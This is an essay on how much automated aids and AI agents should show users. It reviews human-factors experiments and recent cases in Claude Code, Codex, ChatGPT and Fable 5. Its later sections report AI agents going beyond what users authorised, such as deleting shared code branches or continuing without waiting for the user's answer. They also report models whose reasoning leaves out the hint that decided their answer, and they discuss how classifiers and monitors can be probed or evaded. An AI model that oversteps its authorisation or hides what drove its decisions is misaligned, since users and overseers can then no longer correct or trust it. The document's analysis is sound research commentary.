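Detail can also make people worse at rejecting wrong advice. The 2024 paper cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which people with a more transparent aid rejected less wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. Whether a designer should accept this effect depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and extra detail makes people accept 4 percentage points more of its right advice but also 5 points more of its wrong advice.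 In 1,000 decisions, they would make 32 fewer unnecessary overrides but miss 10 more mistakes. The detail would do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

### Why people may check less

One reason people don't catch more errors may be that an explanation replaces their own checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants did another vehicle-assignment task and could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. Participants with the more transparent aid checked less often, but their decisions were no more accurate than other participants'.

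Loft and colleagues considered it a benefit that people checked less, and it may have been one in their experiment, since people saved effort and made about equally good decisions. But an explanation is weaker evidence than an independent check. If a navigation app has an outdated map, its explanation of the route will rely on the same map, and a driver who reads the explanation instead of the road signs will miss the mistake.

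When the stakes were higher, participants did check the aid more often and reject more of its errors, although they also reported more workload. For a decision with serious consequences, a designer could therefore ask the user to check one specific fact, as the greenhouse display did with the thermometer by the door. This would probably help users catch more errors than another graph of the system's reasoning would.

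Explaining an automated aid's advice can raise users' trust without protecting them from its mistakes. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people used an aid that was right 87% of the time. Those who saw an explanation of its advice rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for the others. But when the aid was wrong, participants still followed it 71% of the time, and the explanation made no difference. A company that relied on a customer survey of trust could therefore conclude that its explanation had succeeded, even though customers were no better protected.

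### Telling users how sure the system is

If people don't check the right cases, a designer might try to direct their attention by showing how confident the automation is. The 2024 experiment tested this too, by labelling the aid's advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for 67 of the students. The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. Each label appeared on about half the missions.

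Students paid attention to the labels, but the labels brought no overall improvement. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice and took longer to decide. The more detailed display did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

The labels had limited value because someone with no other information should accept even the "somewhat confident" advice, which had a 60% chance of being right, compared with 40% for the alternative. Accepting all the advice would give the right answer 75% of the time. Rejecting all the "somewhat confident" advice would reduce this to 65%.

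In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft had an aid that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Rejecting low-confidence advice was therefore a good policy, and pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

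A confidence label is most useful if it changes what the user should do. It can do this if low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong, or if the user can quickly check whether it is. A label that only makes people hesitate will slow them down and may cause as many mistakes as it prevents.

Explaining the system in advance may work better. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. In one experiment, some participants learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used. They followed its advice more often and performed better. Another experiment found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside each recommendation. The first result fits the earlier finding that people adjust demand forecasts better when they know what information an algorithm takes into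 account. Users may need this explanation only once, so it doesn't have to take up space on the display.

### Experienced crews and navigators

Extra detail could affect professional operators differently from students in a laboratory, who have little experience of the automation and no other tasks. Professionals know their equipment better but often have more to do.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole nuclear plant. The first two studies examined automation of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks. An interlock might stop a pump from starting while a valve is closed. Crews performed better when the displays made this automation visible.

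The third study found no such benefit. Its automation carried out operating procedures and took control of the plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers had changed both the kind of automation and how they presented it, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Operators can use an interlock's state to answer a specific question, such as why a pump won't start. A program working through a long procedure is harder to summarise, and a separate display is one more place for the crew to look.

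Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They argue that some automation is better left in the background, and give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's skids without the driver's help. A driver in a skid doesn't need to know which wheel the system is braking. But cars still have a lamp that comes on if stability control fails, because the driver can respond by slowing down.

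Results from ships are more favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on this research, transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. However, the navigators' job was to interpret this information, and they might have got less from it if they had also been steering another ship.

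### A US Army study with contradictory results

In a recent study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave 24 US Army aviators four tasks to do at once: keeping a moving circle on a target, managing fuel tanks, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. Software estimated their workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate was too high, the software either proposed automating a task or automated one without asking, depending on the session. It handed tasks back in the same way when the estimate was too low.

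In the transparent sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. The aviators could also use the panel to adjust how the automation made decisions. In the opaque sessions, they had only the switches for automating each task. Every aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations of display and control.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload and harmed multitasking. They recommended opaque displays for demanding phases of flight, with more detail available on request. But the averages in their own results table mostly point the other way:

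| Measure, averaged over both forms of control | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65 | 67 |
| Anticipating what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

The researchers had reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. The table above shows the scores in their original direction. Anyone who reads the reversed scores as ordinary ones will think the transparent display appears to harm performance, and this misreading may explain the published conclusion.

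If the averages are correct, the transparent display improved multitasking and anticipation, somewhat reduced understanding, and barely changed how the aviators rated their own workload. But the panel gave them extra control as well as extra information, so the information may not have caused the improvement. The study is weak evidence for hiding detail from busy pilots, and the researchers would need to resolve the contradiction before anyone used the results to design a cockpit.

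Aviators scored 0.84 for understanding when they approved each change and 0.64 when the automation made it for them. The test of understanding included a question about which tasks had recently been automated, and people are more likely to remember a change they made themselves. When there is time, asking users to approve changes may therefore keep them better informed than a panel that describes changes afterwards.

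### When detail makes people do worse

Two other experiments suggest that the wrong kind of detail can do harm. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) used a driving simulator in which the car sometimes braked automatically. Just before it braked, a voice told some drivers what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead"), and others both.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard the reason drove better and liked the message more. This is probably because drivers can feel a car braking, so the first message adds little, whereas the second directs their attention to the road. This is a reason not to treat Level 1 as the minimum for every message. If users can already see or feel what the automation is doing, a designer can leave that out and give the reason.

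Drivers who heard both messages drove most safely, but they also had more negative feelings. Describing the car's action was therefore harmful only when no reason was given. A designer who chose the message drivers liked best would not have chosen the safest one. Some annoyance is acceptable for safer driving in an occasional emergency, but a driver who hears both messages at every junction may switch the voice off.

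The other study concerned a display with too many numbers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some participants could see the model's formula, which combined either two or eight facts about each apartment. Others saw the same facts and the model's prediction, but not the formula.

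People who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

The model's arithmetic was correct, but it priced some unusual apartments badly, so explaining the formula was also the wrong kind of help. To notice these errors, people needed to judge whether the price made sense for the apartment. A message such as "Few similar apartments in the data" would have pointed them to the likely source of error with far less to read.

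### Letting users choose

If detail helps some people and burdens others, an obvious solution is to let each user choose. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the uncrewed-vehicle task. In their first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose the more or less detailed display. In the second, 88 other students started each mission with the less detailed display and could click to see the rest.

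| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose more detail | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they had the choice than with either fixed display. Having the choice raised their reported workload in the first experiment but not in the second, where they could ignore the button.

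Students sensibly asked for more detail on missions they thought were harder. They rated the difficulty of those missions 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. But they did not ask for it significantly more often when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. The extra information appeared at once and caused little clutter, so the main effort was reading it. In a real control room, where a user may have to leave an important screen to find an explanation, people would probably open it even less.

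In an earlier, more encouraging experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants asked for explanations on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through every explanation, and about as accurately. Detail on demand may therefore be a good replacement for compulsory explanations, even if it doesn't improve on a well-designed fixed display.

Extra detail that users have to open is a poor place for anything that every user must know. Across the two experiments, about one student in five never opened it. Users also look for an explanation only when they suspect a problem, so someone who wrongly believes that all is well has no reason to open it.

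In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) propose that software in control centres for autonomous ships estimate each operator's condition and adjust what it explains, and when. This could spare a busy operator from reading a long explanation. But it would add another automatic function that can make mistakes, and a display that changes by itself may confuse people in the same way as an unexpected change of mode. A designer could avoid much of this risk by keeping the most important information in a fixed place and adapting only the rest.

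### Why the results differ

On balance, the research supports showing some of the automation's reasoning. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of 17 experiments, found that transparency tended to improve operators' awareness and performance without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display. Earlier reviews it discusses also found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

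Practice explains some of the variation. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who used the detailed display in their first 50 missions did no better than those who started with the simpler one. In the last 50 missions, students with the detailed display accepted more right advice, decided faster and were better at telling right advice from wrong. A designer who tests an explanation on newcomers for 20 minutes may therefore reject one that would help regular users. For a product that most people use once, such as a ticket machine, the newcomers' results matter more.

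Time pressure makes explanations less useful. Earlier research by the same group found that transparency did not protect people from the effects of a tight deadline or a second task. Users have to check an explanation against something else to find an error in it, and this check is one of the first things they skip when they are busy. During an emergency stop, a driver has time to read "Obstacle ahead" but not a list of the sensors that detected it.

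**The reliability of the automation** matters because people examine advice more closely when they expect mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared a more reliable aid with a less reliable one. More transparency helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but they still accepted too much wrong advice from the more reliable one. Explanations may therefore help users catch errors least in very reliable systems, where users have seen hundreds of correct recommendations and have little reason to read the next explanation carefully.

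**The design of the display** also varies, so "high transparency" can mean quite different things. In the vehicle task, it meant graphs of the comparison the user was trying to make. In the Army study, it meant a panel showing the automation's estimate of the pilot's workload, which did not directly help with flying. The apartment formula showed how the model worked but not whether it suited the apartment. The graphs save users some of the work of comparing, while the other two kinds of detail give them more to think about.

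### What belongs on the main display

These results support a short main display that concentrates on what users need for their next decision. For the navigation app, a designer might divide the information like this:

| Where | What to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main display | The current action, unless the user can already see or feel it | "Turn left onto Mill Lane" |
| Main display | A brief reason for anything unexpected | "Accident ahead" |
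| Main display | The expected result, if the user might plan around it | "Arriving about 8:40" |
| Main display | Any failure that limits what the user can rely on | "No GPS signal" |
| On demand | Calculations, alternatives and the data behind them | Estimated delays on three routes |
| Instructions or training | What the automation takes into account and what it cannot know | The app does not know the height of the vehicle |

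The evidence is strongest for including brief reasons. When people could see the reasons, they made fewer unnecessary overrides in the vehicle experiments and drove better in the braking experiment. The case for always showing failures comes from accidents such as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, because the transparency experiments did not test hiding failures.

A reason should be specific enough for the user to check. If a navigation app shows "Accident ahead on the main road", a driver who can see that the main road is clear has reason to doubt the message. "Route updated for your convenience" takes up as much space but gives the driver nothing to check. If the app is unsure, it could add "Unconfirmed report", so the driver knows to look at the road before turning. "72% confident" would be less useful, since most drivers would not know what to do differently at 72% than at 85%.

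Details can also move to the main display when they become important. The app should normally show the age of the traffic data only on request, because a driver doesn't need to know that the data are two minutes old. If the connection fails and the data are 40 minutes old, the app should show their age beside the route.

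## What AI assistants and agents should show of their actions, model switches and reasoning

A navigation app suggests turns to a driver, but an AI agent carries out the steps itself. A coding agent fixing a bug in a website's login page may read dozens of files, run commands, rewrite part of the program and pass other parts to other agents, sometimes working for hours. Its designers could show users far more than a navigation app's designers could, and a user who misses an early mistake may not discover it until the agent has built a lot of work on it.

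Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the chat assistant Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes the chat assistant ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Most of it is announcements and complaints, which are better evidence of what people want from a display than of whether it helps them. The main exception is a large experiment on approval requests that Anthropic ran on its own product.

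### Naming the files an agent reads

Claude Code, which runs in a terminal, used to name each file it read and give the number of lines. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, reports that version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and required users to press a keyboard shortcut to see the details.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained the change on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. When the product launched, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. About a year later it often ran for minutes or hours, and users complained that the output was overwhelming. A terminal also has little space and only one font size. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it.

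Developers replied that the file names let them stop a mistake early. One chief technology officer said that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business, so the agent can easily start in the wrong one. The officer saw this at least once a day, and seeing the names for the first three seconds was enough to catch it or to move on to another task with confidence. A count doesn't help with this because it doesn't show whether the files are the right ones.

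A three-second look can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds a mistake. Suppose an agent starts in the wrong place in one task out of 20, and each mistake wastes 20 minutes if nobody notices. A developer who always spots these mistakes saves an average of one minute per task. On these invented figures, looking saves time overall as long as more than one task in 400 starts in the wrong place. An unnecessary interruption does little harm, since the developer can tell the agent to carry on.

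Anthropic's trial is not conclusive, because people can prefer a tidy display that makes them worse at catching mistakes. Its staff may also know their own code and product better than most customers do.

Anthropic responded by changing "verbose mode", an optional setting that had shown nearly everything. According to Cherny, it now showed the file names without the model's reasoning and other clutter, and a further shortcut revealed the rest. Some developers still wanted a separate setting for the names. One pointed out that keeping the old label for a new function would confuse people, and another asked for a temporary message saying where the names had gone.

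The change was hardest on a developer who uses a screen reader, which speaks text aloud. Sighted users can skip lines they don't need, but this developer had to listen to every line in order. The original verbose mode therefore gave too much information, where the changed display had given too little. Detail on demand works only if users can ask for the specific details they need. Another programmer built a free tool, claude-devtools, which reads the session records that Claude Code already keeps on the user's computer and displays them in a more organized form. Users could repair the display themselves because Anthropic had hidden the names from the screen but not deleted them.

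The same choice arises when one agent supervises others. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251, people following a session from another device can watch the actions of a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) when it runs in the foreground. They see only a status for subagents that run in the background, which is the default.

### Keeping a record of what agents tell each other

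When a main agent delegates part of a job, its instructions to the subagent can matter as much as the subagent's actions. Suppose a subagent deletes a folder of customer data. The main agent made the mistake if it told the subagent to delete that folder, but the subagent is at fault if it was told to remove old test files. A developer who sees only the deletion cannot tell which agent to correct.

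In early June 2026, Codex began encrypting the instructions its agents send each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history contains an unreadable string in place of the task description. For a while, developers using GPT-5.5 could not turn this off. OpenAI apparently switched that model back to readable messages, but encryption was still mandatory for the larger versions of GPT-5.6. Some developers reported that tasks failed because the subagent's model could not decrypt its instructions.

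On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of a payment service, complained that the change had removed part of the audit trail, the record used to reconstruct what happened. He suggested that OpenAI could keep encrypting the message that the subagent receives and save a separate readable copy for the user (Vaughan, 2026). In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), Vaughan reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the requested changes and said the protocol was still under development. The complaint was still open in late July.

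OpenAI had not explained the encryption. Some developers suspected the company wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. The Decoder called privacy an equally plausible reason, because encryption lets OpenAI pass on intermediate work without storing readable text on its servers.

Whether Remizov's remedy would work depends on why OpenAI withholds the text. If OpenAI wants to protect privacy, a readable copy on the customer's own computer does little harm. If it wants to prevent distillation, the copy would give competitors the text they need for it. OpenAI would then be protecting its own interests at the expense of customers who need to investigate mistakes.

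Nobody has to read a saved record until something goes wrong, so it takes almost no attention from users, and C in the net-benefit formula is close to zero. Concern about cluttered displays is therefore no reason to leave instructions out of the log. The engineers who serviced the aircraft used for AirAsia flight 8501 did not have such a complete record of its faults.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

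Some messages ask the user to make a decision. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before changing a file or running a command. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu recalls reading every request "extremely carefully" at first and often refusing.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. They could have stopped reading the requests, or 97% of the actions could be fine, just as a doctor can be right to dismiss most drug alerts. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they have not stopped reviewing altogether. Another sign of fatigue is that 62% of users have at some point turned off the checks or told the program to stop asking about commands.

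Anthropic tested users' attention in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Testers knew they were taking part in a study but not that it concerned approvals. Anthropic also tested its automatic checker, auto mode, on the same commands.

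Its published totals imply the following results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Asking a person as well would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943, because the testers caught about one in 20 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

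Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more requests. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, but people who approve without reading also get through more requests, which may explain part of the fall.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who could erase an employer's database by mistake would probably be more careful, so 13.6% may understate the share of dangerous commands that users catch in serious work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still do worse than auto mode.

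### Replacing approval requests with an automatic check

Auto mode lets an agent read files and change those inside the current project without asking. Developers can review and undo these changes with version control, software that stores earlier versions. A separate AI system, called a classifier, checks riskier actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a project's code. The agent set out to delete copies on a shared server, although the user might have meant only those on one computer. The classifier is supposed to block an action like this because it is irreversible and the user didn't clearly authorise it.

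When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. The user gets a request only if the agent needs permission, or if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Most of the classifier's mistakes therefore make the agent try again without interrupting the user.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the excessive ones. With only 52 excessive cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

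Anthropic could have used only its fast first filter, which was stricter. That filter missed only 6.6% of excessive actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic added a slower second check that removed most of these false blocks, and accepted that more of the excessive actions would get through.

Even an imperfect classifier can make an agent's requests for approval much more worth reading. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If the agent asks about every action, only one request in 1,000 concerns a real danger. If it asks only about the actions the classifier blocks, then by the figures above the user sees about five requests per 1,000 actions, and roughly one in six concerns a real danger. The user still won't see the 17% of dangerous actions that the classifier misses.

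Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another AI model judged how severe the harm was.

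Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review changes to high-stakes production systems themselves, and its engineers acknowledge that auto mode may be worse for someone who actually checks each action.

Designers should still consult users, but only on decisions that people can make well. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging because a plan sets the direction of the whole task and is easy to correct early. Some of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan, but either is useful to the agent. By contrast, a person judging the 80th shell command of the afternoon is unlikely to contribute anything.

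### When nobody answers

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, which made the agent continue on its own judgement if the user didn't answer its question within 60 seconds. The screen then showed "No response after 60s — continued without an answer".

Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, traces the change, though Claude compiled most of the timeline. The release notes did not mention the new behaviour. A user reported it as a fault the next day, and 384 people endorsed the report. Users also shared a setting that controlled the delay. Version 2.1.200 turned the behaviour off by default on 3 July.

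A limit on waiting can keep one unanswered question from leaving an agent idle all night, but the agent can infer from silence only that the user is away, busy with another agent or still thinking. Agents ask questions when they may lack information that only the user has, so p in the net-benefit formula, the chance that the automation is wrong, is likely to be unusually high at those moments. The 60-second limit therefore removed the user's input when it was most valuable.

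The on-screen notice did not solve this, because it appeared after the agent had decided. A user returning from lunch could see the decision but might have to undo an hour's work. A better design would let the agent continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the user's answer. If it had to choose, it could pick an easily reversed option and keep the question at the top of the screen.

Designers also need to make sure that users intend the answers they appear to give. An offer to make auto mode the default used to appear in unattended Claude Code sessions, where a stray keypress could accept it before anyone had read it. Anthropic says version 2.1.251 fixed this.

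### Switching models without telling the user

AI companies often send a request to a different model from the one the user selected. The new model may be cheaper, or slower and more careful, or deliberately less capable. If users don't know about the switch, they may blame their own instructions for a poor answer or misjudge the model they think they are using.

In August 2025, a fault in the system that chooses between ChatGPT's models made the newly released GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of a day, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. A label on each reply might have helped users tell that the fault lay in the choice of model.

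OpenAI soon announced another kind of switch in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

The company began testing this later in September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users received no notification. It also cited one user's analysis, which found that the system redirected harmless emotional messages too. Paying subscribers complained to OpenAI about "silent overrides", and TechRadar noted that they could not turn the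 switching off.

By October 2025, some ChatGPT replies carried a note saying "Used GPT-5". In the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (Diana, 2025), a participant quotes OpenAI's help page, which calls the note the "source of truth" and warns that a model may misidentify itself. Asking ChatGPT which model was active had therefore been unreliable. The software that makes the switch should generate the status message, because the model may not have information about the switch.

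The note was also hard to find. One user said it appeared on a computer only when the pointer was over a small icon, and that the mobile app showed nothing. Others in the thread blamed silent routing for duller fiction and suspected that OpenAI's real motive was to save money, but nobody there could establish either claim. Once people know that silent switches happen, they have reason to suspect one whenever an answer disappoints them.

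OpenAI repeated the mistake with Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company's monitors sent suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the command-line program told users about the switch, although OpenAI planned to add the notice everywhere within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user says Codex became slower and "got very different feeling" during the afternoon. The user then searched the program's logs and found GPT-5.2's name.

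By mid-2026, OpenAI was handling such requests more openly in Codex. With some versions of GPT-5.6, users saw a message that their request needed extra safety checks, and they could wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promised that these checks would not switch models without telling the user.

### Fable 5's two kinds of safeguard

Anthropic used both visible and hidden safeguards when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic considered an answer from Opus much better for users than a refusal.

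The hidden safeguard applied to requests for help developing advanced AI models. Fable still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less effective without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities.

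Researchers soon found the paragraph, and critics questioned both the restriction and its secrecy. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the safeguard "secret sabotage", and the researcher Nathan Lambert objected to losing access to an important tool in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was weakening a tool for others while using its own best model for the same research.

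Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and app users would see a notice, while software developers would receive a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the restriction itself remained. Anthropic cited national security and its terms of service, which forbid using the model to build competing systems.

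These cases differ in what users could find out from the product itself:

| Case | What happened to the request | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Another model answered it | Nothing, unless the user asked |
| Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answered it | A notice in one version; otherwise only the logs |
| Fable 5 at launch, biology or cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answered it | A notice each time |
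| Fable 5 at launch, AI development | Fable gave a deliberately weaker answer | Nothing |
| Codex, mid-2026 | It went through an extra safety check | A message and, in some cases, a choice of model |

The weakened answer was worse than an ordinary silent fallback. The user saw the better model's name and apparent effort, but the model's maker had deliberately made the answer less useful. A researcher comparing models could have published a false result, and a user the classifier had flagged by mistake would not have known there was anything to complain about.

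### Whether a notice helps people evade a safeguard

Anthropic had a reason to hide its safeguard that most designers of status messages do not have. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false positives. Anthropic chose an invisible one because it wanted to release the model quickly.

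The argument is sound as far as it goes. A notice tells an honest user that the classifier has made a mistake, but it also tells a malicious user that the classifier is working. If we leave other costs aside, a notice is worthwhile when

**qB > (1 − q)dH**

where q is the share of flagged requests that are innocent, B is the benefit of the notice to an innocent user, d is how much the notice raises a malicious user's chance of success, and H is the harm that a success would do.

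Suppose that 90% of flagged requests are innocent and that a notice saves each of those users an hour. If a successful malicious request would do harm equivalent to 1,000 lost hours, the notice is worthwhile as long as it raises a malicious request's chance of success by less than 0.9 percentage points. If the harm is equivalent to a million hours, the limit falls to about one in 110,000. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why secrecy may be easier to justify when a single success could be disastrous.

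Yet Anthropic showed notices for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared catastrophic misuse, so the severity of the harm can't explain why it hid only the safeguard on AI development. A better explanation is that the visible safeguards were already broad and well tested. An external programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way to defeat them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. If a safeguard still works when attackers know about it, d is small and a notice does little damage.

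By this reasoning, hiding a safeguard is at best a temporary substitute for strengthening it. Secrecy also fails to protect the safeguard if users notice that the answers have changed, as the Codex user did in February. Another drawback is that the hidden safeguard affected innocent users who could neither correct it nor go elsewhere.

Visible fallbacks also have a drawback: Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Many honest users would probably still prefer several visible fallbacks to one hidden one, because if they know about a fallback, they can take an important question to another tool. But a notice doesn't solve the problem for a biologist whose ordinary work triggers the classifier every hour. Anthropic's plan to give some researchers approved access is more useful in that case.

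A notice can also be informative without revealing how the classifier works. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users currently see that a switch has happened and which model wrote the reply, and a help page lists the broad topics that can cause one. The checks also cover web pages, files and other material the model reads, so users may trigger them without typing anything sensitive. Without a notice, users would have almost no chance of working this out.

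If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide whether to send it to a less capable model. With switching on, Opus keeps answering until the user changes back. The label on each reply is therefore important, because a user who missed the first notice could otherwise keep relying on the wrong model. Version 2.1.251 of Claude Code also lets developers write their own rules to block, confirm or annotate a switch.

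None of this shows how a notice affects people in distress, the users OpenAI's routing was meant to help. They might take "Used GPT-5" to mean that the machine had judged them. A designer could word the notice gently and put it below the reply, but should test it with clinicians and users before assuming that showing or hiding it is kinder.

### How much of the model's reasoning to show

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. When OpenAI launched its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model.

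If the chain of thought reflects how the model reaches its answers, OpenAI can search it for signs that the model is trying to manipulate someone. But training the model to write only polite or acceptable thoughts could remove those signs without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid such training, and it did not want to show users the thoughts of a model that had not been trained to keep them acceptable.

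Hiding reasoning from users might preserve information for the people who oversee the model, because the company then doesn't have to make the reasoning presentable. But those people work for the company, and outsiders cannot check what they find or whether they look. The argument also doesn't justify hiding the reasoning from an independent auditor, since the company wouldn't have to make it presentable for an auditor either.

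Competition remains a strong motive for hiding reasoning. Anthropic's current Fable models block attempts to extract their reasoning and don't pass such requests to another model. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic choose when to offer developers summaries of the reasoning, but don't offer the raw text. It quotes a developer who used Codex's reasoning to work out why a task had failed, until that reasoning disappeared. Hyrax also argues that when auditors ask why an agent acted, it isn't acceptable to answer that the vendor encrypted the reasoning.

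However, the raw text would not always give auditors the true reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Both models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the result shows that a plausible chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer, and a summary of that chain of thought will probably omit it too.

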